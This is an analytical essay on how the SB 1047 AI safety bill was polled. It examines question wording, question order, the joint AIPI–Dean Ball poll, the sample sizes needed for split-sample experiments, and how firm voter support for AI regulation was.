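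Binder then gave respondents more information about the proposal's "core provisions" and asked again, and support rose from 77 to 82 percent. The memo does not give the wording of this information or mention any arguments against the proposal. The same 800 people answered both times, so sampling error is not a serious concern, but people who hear more from one side tend to move towards that side. The size of that shift is useful for a supporter's campaign to know. A legislator would also want to know how far support falls after an opposing message, which Binder did not report. The memo's figures by race, all above 80 percent, also come from this second question.

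YouGov's preface told respondents that the California legislature had passed the bill and that it "could have national impacts" because so many AI companies are in the state. This gave people in other states a reason to care and may have made the bill seem more respectable. Strong support was 54 percent, compared with 55 percent in Binder's very different sample. Because the bill was obscure, these figures more likely reflect a description that made strong support easy to choose than strong feelings about the bill.

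AIPI's July poll presented both sides, with 47 words for supporters and 55 for opponents, whose arguments came last, just before respondents answered. Opponents therefore had little to complain about on length and order. The content was less fair. AIPI had the opponents accuse supporters of "fear mongering" but included no comparable insult on the supporters' side. The accusation may have made some respondents dislike the opponents or convinced others that the danger was exaggerated, but it gave them no information about the bill. The basic description, which respondents read before either side's arguments, also borrowed from the supporters' language by mentioning catastrophic harm caused by companies that failed to take "appropriate precautions".

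Bold Decision's question gave only the case against the bill and worked much of it into the description. It introduced just one argument with "Some say", that companies would leave, and presented the fines on start-ups and the orders from bureaucrats as facts about the bill. Respondents have no reason to discount a pollster's summary of a bill, as they might an argument they know comes from one side. The question never mentioned safety, testing or any harm the bill aimed to prevent.

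### What came before the question, and what answers it allowed

Bold Decision asked about SB 1047 in its fourth question. Just before it, respondents read that California had long led the world in high technology, that many people expected AI to benefit consumers, and that experts estimated AI could bring $400 billion in investment and "up to 11 million new jobs" to the state within five years. Eighty percent then said it was "very" or "somewhat" important for California to lead the AI industry. Rosenblatt's memo gives no source for the estimate. California had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so 11 million more would have been a roughly 60 percent increase.

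A person who has just said that leading the AI industry matters, and then reads that a bill would drive AI companies away, has to oppose the bill to stay consistent. The stem also ended with "Given everything you just read", which invited respondents to count the jobs figure. The published results don't show how many of the 46 percent opposed the bill for this reason, because everyone answered the questions in the same order. In July, AIPI followed the better practice of asking its main question before its fourteen follow-ups.

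Question order also affects later results. The Chamber found that voters preferred federal to state rules, by 51 to 25 percent, but it asked this immediately after the passage about bureaucrats in Sacramento. Rosenblatt's summary says that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hurt innovation and jobs, but none of the five published questions asked about this. The claim about jobs was in the text that respondents read, and the memo attributed it to them.

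The YouGov poll shows how much the answer options affect the results. On the first question, 78 percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were not sure. The second question asked whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject the bill. Its results had no "not sure" category, with 80 percent for signing and 20 percent for rejecting. If everyone who had a view on the first question kept it, about four in five of the unsure respondents chose "reject." The client's headline included the 80 percent but omitted the 20 percent.

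In July AIPI had also asked Californians whether Newsom should sign, and it did offer "not sure" as an answer. In that poll, 52 percent wanted him to sign, 14 percent wanted a veto and 34 percent were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 79 percent wanted him to sign, almost the same as YouGov's 80. The populations and question wording differed, so the match may be partly luck, but headline figures of 80 and 52 percent can describe nearly the same balance of opinion.

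### The quarrel over the Chamber's question

The Chamber gave its result to Politico's California newsletter just before the Assembly's vote on 28 August, without publishing the full results. Lovely obtained the wording that day, and the Chamber posted it online some hours later. Wiener told Lovely it was the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen and described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Both wanted the bill to pass, but a Democratic strategist with no connection to it, whom Lovely did not name, also criticized the question, calling it "really badly biased", and was surprised that it had produced only 46 percent opposition.

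Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill, pointing to the text on financial penalties. Her defence holds for the size of the fines but not for the companies that would pay them. The bill's opening findings mention start-ups only as a group that the state should help to gain access to computing power. Rosenblatt did not comment before Lovely's article came out.

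Bold Decision's poll was not a push poll under the strict definition, although Wiener called it one. The firm interviewed about a thousand people, signed its memo and published its figures, though late, whereas push pollsters rarely report any results, according to the journalism school Poynter (2016). The strategist's term, "push question", is more accurate. Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017) uses it for a harsh question inside a message test.

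Roll Call accepts push questions with "even incorrect information", while AAPOR expects the statements in a message test to be true. The line about small start-ups fails AAPOR's standard. The more serious fault was how the Chamber used the answers. As a message test, the poll showed that 46 percent of voters opposed the bill after reading only hostile claims about it, some of them false, and that 28 percent still supported it. This would be useful for planning an advertising campaign, but the memo ran the heading "46% oppose SB1047" and mentioned only in the text below that voters had first been "presented information". The same criticism applies, more mildly, to Binder's 82 percent, which was also measured after one-sided messages.

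### What sceptics of regulation said about AIPI's wording

Published criticism by the bill's opponents of AIPI's July wording is hard to find. In September, AIPI acknowledged "criticism of past public opinion research" showing wide support, but did not name a critic or explain the objection. It presented its joint poll with Dean Ball as a response to that criticism. Astral Codex Ten instead describes the joint poll as the supporters' answer to the Chamber's biased poll. Both accounts could be true. The strategist Lovely quoted thought AIPI's question was "much fairer" than the Chamber's, but conceded that people could argue about which points AIPI had chosen for each side.

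That concession can be tested against what a serious critic believed. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Ball said that nobody knew what "reasonable care" would mean for fast-changing models, or what it would mean for a model to have "materially enabled" a disaster. He also found it very hard to imagine how companies could keep releasing powerful open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, under such a law. But he said that some attacks on Wiener had been overstated.

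AIPI's July stem included the concern about open source but not the uncertainty about legal standards, which critics were raising that summer. It gave opponents the familiar complaints about regulation and an accusation of fear-mongering, and a sceptic could fairly object that it left out the stronger objections. One follow-up question gives a weak hint that the omissions mattered. When AIPI repeated both sets of arguments and asked which one people agreed with more, 57 percent chose the supporters' and 16 percent the opponents'. Since 20 percent had opposed the bill, some opponents evidently did not see their own reasons in the list.

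A later critique gives a better idea of what industry-friendly readers look for. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours technology-led growth, attacked an AI survey by Blue Rose Research, a firm whose report tested messages for Democrats. ITIF objected to false choices, such as one between helping workers and letting tech companies profit while eliminating jobs. It also objected that respondents read loaded claims about a rigged economy before giving their views, and that Blue Rose led with the most alarming figure and buried an almost even split between optimists and pessimists.

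AIPI's main July question avoids the first fault, since respondents could read both cases and simply oppose the bill. The paired statements in its early-August poll do not. As AIPI reported them, 23 percent thought the bill should be less strict and agreed that it went too far and might chill innovation, while 55 percent thought it should stay as it was and agreed that AI needed a "safety first approach". Each answer combined a position with a reason, so someone who wanted clearer legal standards, as Ball did, but had no strong feelings about innovation had no suitable answer. The Chamber's poll does worse on ITIF's second objection, because it mentioned the 11 million jobs before asking its question.

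### Testing a stem by experiment

All these judgements about wording involve some guesswork, because the polls also differed in their samples and dates. A split-sample experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning half of the respondents to one wording and half to another, so any difference beyond chance must come from the wording. With 1,000 interviews, each half has a margin of error of about ±4.4 points before weighting, and the difference between the halves has one of about ±6.2. That is precise enough to measure an effect anywhere near 37 points, and it requires no extra interviews. None of the four polls did this, and no published experiment appears to have measured the difference between the SB 1047 wordings.

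AIPI's own later polling comes close to demonstrating the effect. AIPI reported that most voters opposed a local data centre without AI safeguards, but most supported the same facility once safety rules were attached. AIPI interpreted this as demand for safeguards, which is plausible. The result also means that one clause about safeguards can reverse a majority, and the Binder stem centres on such a clause. How to interpret the result depends on whether the same people answered both versions. If they did, some may have supported the second because it was clearly better than the first.

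A control group also helps. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the American public, included a small experiment on support for a company's AI project, with one version that had safeguards, one that had none and a control. The control made it possible to separate any support gained because a project has safeguards from any support lost because the question points out that it has none, which a comparison of only the first two versions would mix together.

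A conjoint experiment can test several features of a bill at once. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compared two hypothetical proposals, chose one, and rated their support for each. The proposals varied in purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), in who would write the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and in whether the rules would be national or international. Because the features vary separately, researchers can estimate how much each one changes support, averaged over the others. For a bill like SB 1047, the features could be the $100 million threshold, the size of the fine, and the choice between an agency and the Attorney General. The results would show which words in the Chamber's question lowered support.

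One limit of these experiments is that respondents may not understand the subject. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examined whether reading about AI in human-like terms changes people's views, and included questions about how well AI safety testing works. The researchers expected people without a background in computing to know little about such testing. Testing was the main duty described in both Binder's and AIPI's questions. Many respondents probably assumed it would work like crash tests for cars, although experts disagreed about whether any existing test could detect the dangers the bill described.

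Another check is for a different organisation to ask about the same subject in its own words. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, designed a poll of 2,444 American adults as a conceptual replication of an earlier YouGov survey on AI. Rewording a question tests whether the result depends on the wording, which YouGov's repeat of Binder's question could not do because it changed only the sample.

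### A checklist for any stem

- Find the version of the bill that was current on the first day of interviews, and check whether later amendments changed anything in the stem.
- Look up the bill's definition of a covered company and put it in place of the stem's phrase, such as "advanced AI companies" or "small startups". If the sentence now sounds absurd or much less alarming, the phrase was misleading.
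- Divide any fine in the stem by the penalty rate in the bill to find out how big a company would have to be to pay it.
- Check whether each claim about the bill's effects appears as one side's argument or as a fact. Predictions about jobs and disasters belong with the arguments.
- Compare the arguments for each side with what its best-informed advocates wrote that month.
- Read every earlier question, including its introduction, and treat a result as a message test if arguments or new facts came before it.
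- See whether respondents could answer "not sure", and calculate support among those with an opinion before comparing two polls.
- If the sponsor has published only percentages, ask for the full questionnaire, and do not cite the result until it arrives.

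## The question a supporter and a critic wrote together

In September 2024, Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, tried another way to answer complaints about wording: he wrote a poll on SB 1047 with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill. Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree settle the method before anyone sees the result. Ball's opposition was sincere. He later served as an AI adviser in the White House, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* still described him in 2025 as a prominent critic of SB 1047.

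### What went into the stem

The 1,018 likely voters first read a short description of the bill. It would set requirements for developers of "large AI models", including safety protocols, audits and compliance certification. It would also create a state board to regulate the models and let the Attorney General bring civil actions for violations. Respondents then read one argument from each side, of about the same length (37 words for opponents and 39 for supporters). Opponents feared that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they thought essential for competition, innovation and even safety research. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and said California must ensure that developers take precautions.

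AIPI credited both men with the questions but did not record who proposed which phrase, so Ball's public objections are the best guide to what he contributed. A few weeks later he told Rozenshtein and colleagues that a company releasing an open-source model has no way to watch what people do with it, while OpenAI can see what its users ask ChatGPT. Liability for misuse would therefore fall hardest on companies like Meta that give their models away. The question's argument about open source and concentrated power is close to his own.

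AIPI gave up some favourable language. The July question, which AIPI (2024) wrote alone, described safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm. The September description mentioned neither, and what remained sounded like paperwork and enforcement. It also overstated the board's role, since under the final text the board would have approved updates to the bill's thresholds but would not have regulated individual models. Both changes made the bill less attractive, so high support is harder to attribute to the description.

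In the July stem, opponents warned of red tape, harm to small developers and companies leaving California, and accused supporters of "fear mongering". The main question dropped all of this too, though most opponents would have wanted to keep everything except the accusation. The main question still left out the $100 million threshold, although "large AI models" was closer to the bill than July's "advanced AI".

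### A lead that shrank

AIPI published five results from the poll. Net support, in the second-to-last column, is the percentage siding with the bill minus the percentage siding against it. An asterisk marks a figure calculated by subtraction.

| What respondents chose between | Bill's side % | Other side % | Unsure % | Net | Bill's side among those with an opinion % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting or opposing the bill | 62 | 25 | 13* | +37 | 71 |
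| Fuller arguments from each side | 54 | 28 | 18* | +26 | 66 |
| Well-known supporters and opponents, with arguments | 48 | 33 | 19 | +15 | 59 |
| Fear of bad actors or of concentrated power | 54 | 31 | 15* | +23 | 64 |
| California leading or only the federal government | 47 | 34 | 19* | +13 | 58 |

The fuller arguments included two new points against the bill: that AI laws should focus on current harms, and that long-term risks are a matter for the national government. In the question with names, the listed supporters were the majority of the state legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the service workers' union SEIU California. The listed opponents were Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society groups, and many AI start-ups and investors. Respondents also read that the bill's vague language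 and burdensome rules could hurt smaller companies. Ball's complaint about unclear legal standards appeared here, but not in the main question.

The lead fell 11 points at each step, from +37 to +26 to +15. Chance explains little of the fall, because the margin of error on a lead in this poll is about ±6 points and the same people answered all three questions. But the fall doesn't quite establish that support erodes as voters learn more, because AIPI changed what it asked as well as what it told people. A voter can support a bill while finding the other side's case more convincing on some point, and someone who likes the bill may be unwilling to say they "side with" Elon Musk.

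Between the question on the bill and the one with fuller arguments, the bill's side lost 7 points in both parties, falling from 68 to 61 among Democrats and from 53 to 46 among Republicans. In the question with names, it fell another 11 points among Democrats, to 50, but barely changed among Republicans, at 47. Complaints about regulation would normally sway Republicans more, so the Democratic drop more likely came from seeing Pelosi and Breed among the opponents. A version with the same arguments and no names would have settled this, but AIPI did not ask one.

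AIPI described support in the question with names as "strong across party lines". The bill's side led in every party but did not exceed 50 percent in any of them. Even on the question least favourable to the bill, its 15-point lead was well outside the margin of error.

AIPI's July poll had also asked which side's arguments people agreed with more. The lead was +39 on the bill and +41 on the arguments, so it did not shrink when AIPI alone had chosen the arguments. Arguments that Ball had helped to choose cut the lead from +37 to +26. The 15-point difference between +41 and +26 is larger than the combined margin of error of about 10 points. The polls differed in population and date, but the simplest explanation is that Ball supplied better arguments for his side than AIPI had.

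### State or federal

One result in the joint poll seems to directly contradict the Chamber of Commerce's polling. Colson and Ball found that 47 percent of voters wanted California to take the lead in regulating AI if Congress remained inactive, while 34 percent thought only the federal government should handle it. A month earlier, in Rosenblatt's poll for the Chamber, voters had preferred regulation at the federal level by 51 to 25 percent.

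The two results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. The Chamber asked which level of government was best, and people who wanted one national law answered "federal". The joint question asked what California should do if no national law came. Someone who would prefer Congress to act, but would rather have a state law than none, belongs with the 51 percent in the first poll and the 47 percent in the second. If both polls reached the same kind of voter, at least 17 of the Chamber's 51 points (51 − 34), or a third, must have come from people who would not choose "only the federal government" in the joint question.

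The Chamber's question measured what respondents would ideally want, but Congress had passed no comparable law, so the joint question was closer to the decision Newsom faced. In his veto message, he accepted that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The joint question also included the best argument for the federal option, that a patchwork of state laws would confuse companies and deter innovation.

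The AI Policy Institute's earlier wording had given opponents a much less appealing option. In July the institute reported 57 percent for California leading and 16 percent for avoiding "harsh regulations". The share choosing the alternative doubled once Ball had helped to rewrite it as a case for a single national rulebook.

Neither 2024 question let voters answer that both the states and the federal government should regulate AI. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* did, in a national survey of 1,022 voters published in 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. It found that 73 percent wanted both. The children's advocacy group opposed the ban, so this is an advocacy poll too. Still, a large group that wants both would explain how two polls could push the same voters towards opposite answers.

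### How people read the result

Supporters of the bill treated the joint poll as vindication. Astral Codex Ten called it an "adversarial collaboration" to find a fair wording and cited the 62–25 result as proof that the average Californian backed the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz argued more carefully in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, comparing the new 37-point lead with July's 39-point lead and concluding that question wording had not substantially distorted AIPI's earlier polls. He wanted more polls like this one, and wanted people to remember the result the next time they heard that AIPI's questions were biased.

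On the main question he has a point. AIPI's lead in early August was 40 points, so the three leads with published figures are within 3 points of one another. But the inference is weaker than it looks, because the margin of error on the difference between July and September is about ±10 points. Between those two polls, Senator Wiener also amended the bill, AIPI switched to likely voters and the share of unsure respondents fell. A friendly wording in July could have added several points that one of these changes then concealed. His conclusion also doesn't extend to AIPI's follow-up questions, where the joint wording produced noticeably different answers.

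Ball agreed to the poll's wording but, according to Mowshowitz, said explicitly that voters' preferences should not determine whether the bill was good. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board Ball sits, reported that in his essay after the veto, *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called it "a sweeping bill" that was "biting off more than it could chew". He suggested breaking it into smaller pieces and asking separately about audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. He also told Rozenshtein and colleagues that requiring companies to publish their safety plans was a good idea in general. A single support-or-oppose question cannot show that a critic like Ball liked parts of the bill.

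In the same essay, Ball treated public feeling about AI as a danger. Astral Codex Ten quotes his warning that safety advocates could join forces with unions and other critics of technology, and that "given public sentiment about AI" this might be the easiest path. He thought many of the Hollywood actors who backed SB 1047 simply disliked AI and knew little about catastrophic risk. If most voters felt the same way, the 62 percent would measure hostility to AI in general. The Chamber's own poll counts against this. Before respondents read anything about jobs or the bill, 33 percent had a positive view of AI, 26 percent had a negative one, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Even if everyone with a negative view supported SB 1047, they would make up less than half of its supporters.

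### What a shared wording settles

Joint wording removes the most common objection to an advocacy poll, that the sponsor chose weak or insulting arguments for the other side. Readers can't easily dismiss the question's wording as a caricature of the bill when a critic and a supporter have both approved it. The agreement also restrains the sponsor before the results come in, when restraint matters most.

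But Ball could approve the question only for himself. The Chamber cared about investment, jobs and start-ups, and the main question mentioned none of them. Ball's concern about open-source AI was one of the most serious objections among people who followed the subject, but a voter who does not know what open-source AI is can hardly weigh its loss against a biological weapon, even if both arguments get the same number of words. A Chamber lobbyist writing the question instead of Ball would probably have insisted on mentioning that companies might leave the state, and the lead might have been smaller. The 15-point lead on a question that mentioned innovation and small companies is weak support for that guess.

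As far as AIPI said, the agreement covered only the questions. AIPI used the same kind of web panel, weighting and English-only interviews as it had all summer. If panel members liked regulation more than other voters did, fair wording would not have removed that bias. The respondents were also new to the subject, and Mowshowitz conceded that voters who had not thought much about the issue might not care about it.

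### How many people an experiment needs

A jointly written question yields one result that both sides accept in advance, while a split-sample experiment measures how much the result depends on the wording. In 2026, the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris reported in his newsletter, Strength In Numbers, that different versions of the same broad policy question had shifted opinion on immigration and transgender rights by up to 60 points.

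The required sample depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose a pollster wants to detect a 10-point difference, with 50 percent support under one stem and 60 percent under another. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when there is no effect, and should catch a real one 80 percent of the time. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The number of people per version is then

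*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

which gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10², or about 385. Multiplied by a design effect of 1.3, as in AIPI's September poll, that becomes about 500 people per version.

Colson and Ball could have shown half of their sample the July wording and half their new one. Detecting a 10-point difference four times out of five would take about 1,000 interviews in total, almost exactly the number AIPI bought. A sample that size from July's panel would have been too small, because the panel's design effect of 2.8 raises the requirement to nearly 1,100 people per version. Checking Mowshowitz's conclusion that the old wording made little difference would also take a larger sample. Detecting a 5-point effect requires about 2,000 people per version, roughly four times as many as a 10-point effect. A difference as large as the 37-point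 gap between the Chamber's poll and AIPI's early-August one would have shown up with a few dozen people reading each version.

Experiments of this size are routine. *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, 2023) describes one from May 2020, in which the polling group Data for Progress varied how it framed government health care and paid family leave for about 3,000 people. The aim was to learn how much of the gap between issue polls and ballot results came from voters' preference for leaving things as they are. For SB 1047, 1,500 interviews would have been enough to test the Chamber's wording, AIPI's July wording and the joint one. The experiment could not have decided which wording was fairest, so the two sides would still have needed an agreement like the one between Colson and Ball.

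According to Mowshowitz, AIPI randomized the order of the two arguments in the joint poll, so about 500 people should have ended with the case for the bill and about 500 with the case against it. The press release gives only the combined figure for the two orders.

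## Checking how firm the support is

In its early-August release on SB 1047, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) quoted its director, Daniel Colson, as saying there was an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill. AIPI's poll found 65 percent support, but most of those supporters had probably learned of the bill from the poll. Whether their answers amounted to a mandate depends on how many would have answered the same way a month later and how many would have held a "no" vote against their legislator.

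### Answers from people with no prior view

People readily answer survey questions on subjects they have never thought about. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) studied this using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides between interviews and then changed back. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1956 answers would have matched their 1958 answers better than their 1960 ones, but they matched both about equally well.

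That pattern fits a population in which a small group has a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If the answers split evenly, the correlation between any two interviews equals the fixed group's share of the population, however many years apart they are. Converse concluded that fewer than one person in five had a real opinion on this question. Political scientists call the other answers non-attitudes. Some later researchers thought Converse overstated the case and that vague questions caused much of the switching.

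Random answering can't explain the SB 1047 polls on its own, because it pulls results towards an even split, and supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one in AIPI's July poll. Respondents with no view of the bill are more likely to take one from the question's wording than to answer at random, which would help explain how two polls in the same month could differ by 37 points.

The AI Policy Institute's July topline lists all fifteen questions in order, so a reader can look for signs that people answered without a settled opinion. None of the questions asked whether respondents had heard of SB 1047. The table shows the five questions that asked people to choose between the bill's side and the other side. The last column is the bill's share among those who chose a side.

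| Question number and subject | For the bill % | Against % | Not sure % | Share for the bill % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Support or oppose the bill | 59 | 20 | 22 | 75 |
| 10. Agree more with supporters or opponents | 57 | 16 | 27 | 78 |
| 11. How state representatives should vote | 47 | 15 | 38 | 76 |
| 12. Whether Newsom should sign | 52 | 14 | 34 | 79 |
| 13. Effect on the respondent's own vote | 38 | 16 | 47 (no difference) | 70 |

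By the eleventh question, respondents had read each side's arguments twice and judged eight provisions one at a time, but 38 percent still did not know how their representatives should vote, and 34 percent did not know whether Newsom should sign. Because the same people answered every question, at least 12 percent of respondents, or a fifth of the bill's supporters, said they supported the bill but did not say that their legislator should vote for it. Some may have wanted to leave the decision to their legislators, but a legislator can hardly count their answers as demands for a "yes" vote.

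Independents were the least certain. Although 51 percent of them supported the bill, 48 percent did not know how their representatives should vote. Among Democrats, 66 percent wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but only 56 percent wanted their representatives to vote for it. The Newsom question asked respondents to suppose that the legislature had already passed the bill, and Democrats may have taken that as a recommendation from a body their party controls. Republican support was nearly the same on both questions, at 38 and 39 percent.

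AIPI's fourteenth question was whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and the results have no "not sure" category. Sixty percent of respondents chose "just right". So did 60 percent of independents, though only 40 percent of independents had just said that Newsom should sign the bill. A middle option is an easy choice for someone with no view, so the 60 percent is poor evidence that Californians had weighed how strict the bill was.

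The early-August poll asked a more detailed question about whistleblower protections. Sixty-nine percent of respondents wanted broad protections that covered contractors and any safety concern, and 17 percent wanted narrow ones for direct employees who report violations of a company's safety policy. So 86 percent took a side on a drafting point that few people outside the legislature and lobbying groups had considered. Pollsters can detect answers given without much prior thought by first asking people how much they have thought about a subject and how important it is to them, then comparing those who have thought about it with those who haven't.

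### Whether the bill would change a vote

People can hold a firm opinion on an issue without caring enough to vote on it, so pollsters need to measure salience separately. They can ask an open question about the state's most important problem before mentioning AI, or have people rank a list of issues. In its July poll, AIPI instead asked whether respondents would be more or less likely to vote for their representative if that person had supported SB 1047. 38 percent said more likely, 16 percent said less likely, and 47 percent said it would make no difference.

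Poll questions that ask whether a lawmaker's vote on a bill would make people more likely to support that lawmaker predict votes poorly. People who like the bill can answer "more likely" just to show that they like it. The question also isolates one issue, while a real ballot shows a party label next to a name and voters have many other things on their minds. In practice, few people know how their representative voted on the bill. And voters who were already certain to support a candidate cannot become more likely to do so.

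The July poll's results allow an estimate of the effect of voters whose choice is already certain. AIPI's overall figures fit a sample that was about half Democratic, a quarter independent and a quarter Republican. "More likely" led "less likely" by 36 points among Democrats, 14 among independents and 5 among Republicans. About 18 points of the overall 22-point lead therefore came from Democrats (0.5 × 36), most of whom would vote for a Democratic legislator anyway. Independents and Republicans contributed just under 5 points (0.25 × 14 + 0.25 × 5), and their effect on the vote would be that large only if they all did what they told the pollster. Democrats' answers matter more in districts where two Democrats face each other in November, which California's primary system allows.

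The 47 percent figure for people who saw no difference is probably too low, because the question invites respondents to name an effect. AIPI also acknowledged that AI was less salient than other issues, which it attributed to the technology's moderate effects so far, and this supports a cautious reading. Sponsors who use the same kind of question elsewhere, as in New York, face the same problem.

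### When voters decide for themselves

Californians never voted on SB 1047, but they regularly vote on ballot propositions, and pollsters ask about many of these months in advance. In *Who Changes Their Minds?*, Jarvis (2015) compared early polls with results for 89 California propositions between 1998 and 2010. The Field Poll, a long-running state survey, read people the official ballot text, so respondents and voters generally judged the same words. The first poll came four months before the election on average.

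Support for the propositions differed by only 1.4 points on average between the first poll and the final vote, but opposition grew by nearly 18 points. The undecided mostly voted no, or skipped the measure or the election. Among people with an opinion, support fell by nearly 11 points, and the average lead shrank by nearly 20. Only 14 propositions did better than in their first poll, and 17 did worse by more than 20 points. The last poll before the election was a good guide, with a correlation of 0.87 with the result among people with an opinion, compared with 0.38 for the first poll.

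The poll that Colson wrote with Dean Ball put support for SB 1047 at 71 percent among those with an opinion. From there, an average decline would have left the bill at about 60 percent, a comfortable win. To lose, it would have had to drop more than 21 points, and about one in five of Jarvis's propositions dropped by more than 20. This is a rough estimate. Colson and Ball gave respondents an argument against the bill, so their result may already reflect some of the decline. But AI companies and their investors could have paid for a much bigger opposition campaign than most propositions face.

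Jarvis's data suggest that wording can shift a poll result even when no advocate chooses it. In 2000 the Field Poll first described Proposition 21 with a short official text that the state expected most counties to print, and found 30 percent in favour and 47 percent against. When the state announced that most voters would see a different official text, the Field Poll used that text and found 55 percent in favour and 32 percent against. Voters later passed the proposition.

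National research suggests that support for a very popular bill may fall by more than the average between poll and ballot. In *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (Grossmann 2022), Jonathan Robinson of the voter-data firm Catalist described a study he did with the political scientists John Sides and Christopher Warshaw. They compared about 200 ballot results with estimates of opinion in the same state. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7, so issue polls are informative, but the largest majorities shrank the most. Surveys implied that 86 percent of Nevadans supported background checks on all gun sales, but only 50.4 percent of voters backed them in 2016.

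The shrinkage did not favour either party overall. Conservative measures that polled well, such as parental consent for abortion, also did worse at the ballot box than in polls. *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (Morris, 2021) found a pattern that matters for California. In heavily Democratic states, liberal measures such as gun control did consistently worse than polls suggested. Morris thought this might be partly because polls sample all adults, who are a little more liberal than voters, though this could not explain why support for popular conservative measures shrank too.

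Robinson's main explanation is that people hesitate to change current law. In 2022 Robinson and colleagues tested this on about 6,000 people. Some read an ordinary issue question, some read a version that stressed the change from current law, and some read ballot-style language. Stressing the change reduced support, mostly among people who were unsure or only weakly in favour, but it explained only part of the gap and did not always work in the expected direction. AIPI's July sample had many such people, including the fifth of supporters who would not say that their legislator should vote for the bill.

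Polls are also subject to ordinary error. In The American Prospect (2011), the political scientist Dan Hopkins compared 438 poll questions on state ballot measures from 2003 to 2010 with the results, and found an average error of 7.8 points. In more than a quarter of the polls, the error was large enough to erase a 56–36 lead. On most subjects the errors did not lean strongly either way, except on topics where people may hide their views, such as bans on same-sex marriage, which did 8.3 points better than polls predicted. Few people would be embarrassed to tell a web survey what they think of AI safety rules, so this bias is unlikely to affect polls on SB 1047.

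### Surveys with no bill to promote

Some organisations ask about AI rules without campaigning for a bill. Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,601 adults through YouGov for the *Carnegie California AI Survey*, in English or Spanish, in June and July 2025. The margin of error was ±3.4 points. They work with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that takes no institutional position on public policy. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work with a grant.

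In that survey, 77 percent agreed that government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and give a detailed plan for preventing harm, including 57 percent who agreed strongly. These were central duties in SB 1047. A year earlier, 67 percent of AIPI's respondents had supported required tests for large models, and 74 percent had supported safety measures for advanced ones. But Carnegie's question was easy to agree with, because Carnegie asked people whether they agreed with a statement, which tends to draw more agreement than a choice between two positions, and gave no argument against testing.

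The finding on the trade-off with innovation has a similar weakness. Fifty-three percent strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, including 60 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans, and only 3 percent strongly disagreed. In the same survey, 66 percent said that AI was important to California's economic growth and competitiveness. People can easily hold both views when nobody tells them what they would give up for safety, and the Chamber of Commerce's poll showed how differently they respond to a claim that it would lead to job losses.

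The survey also casts doubt on how much people cared about the dangers SB 1047 was meant to prevent. When Carnegie asked which AI risks worried people most, 72 percent chose invasion of privacy and 38 percent chose help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Klaus and colleagues could not tell whether the lower figure reflected considered judgement or low awareness. Other dangers the bill covered ranked higher, with 61 percent choosing cybersecurity harms and 56 percent loss of human control. A campaign for the bill that led with biological weapons would have appealed to one of the less common worries.

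Answers about the CalCompute cluster were especially soft. In AIPI's July poll, Republicans supported a "public cloud computing platform" by 46 to 15 percent, with 39 percent unsure. When Carnegie asked about a state-run platform meant to make AI "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable for all", more Republicans opposed it (42 percent) than favoured it. The polls were a year apart and used different samples, but the simplest explanation is that many Republicans had no settled view of public computing and reacted to the state's role, or to words like "equitable". Among all adults, support was 54 percent in AIPI's poll and 45 percent in Carnegie's.

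Many respondents to Carnegie's survey were also undecided. Twenty-two percent did not know whether AI would make California's economy better or worse, and 36 percent did not know whether such technologies would help produce good policy. On one question, though, 83 percent of registered voters supported legal protection for whistleblowers at technology companies, compared with 60 percent of unregistered respondents. So the usual worry that polls of all adults exaggerate support for regulation may not apply to AI.

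### AI in the November 2026 elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave a better test of salience than any question about a hypothetical vote, though the result still depends on how pollsters ask. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was the lowest-ranked option in his post-election poll, with 1 percent naming it as what drove their vote (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The NBC News exit poll asked people to rate data centers, the large computing sites that run AI, as a factor in their vote for Congress. Twenty-three percent called them crucial and another 33 percent a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

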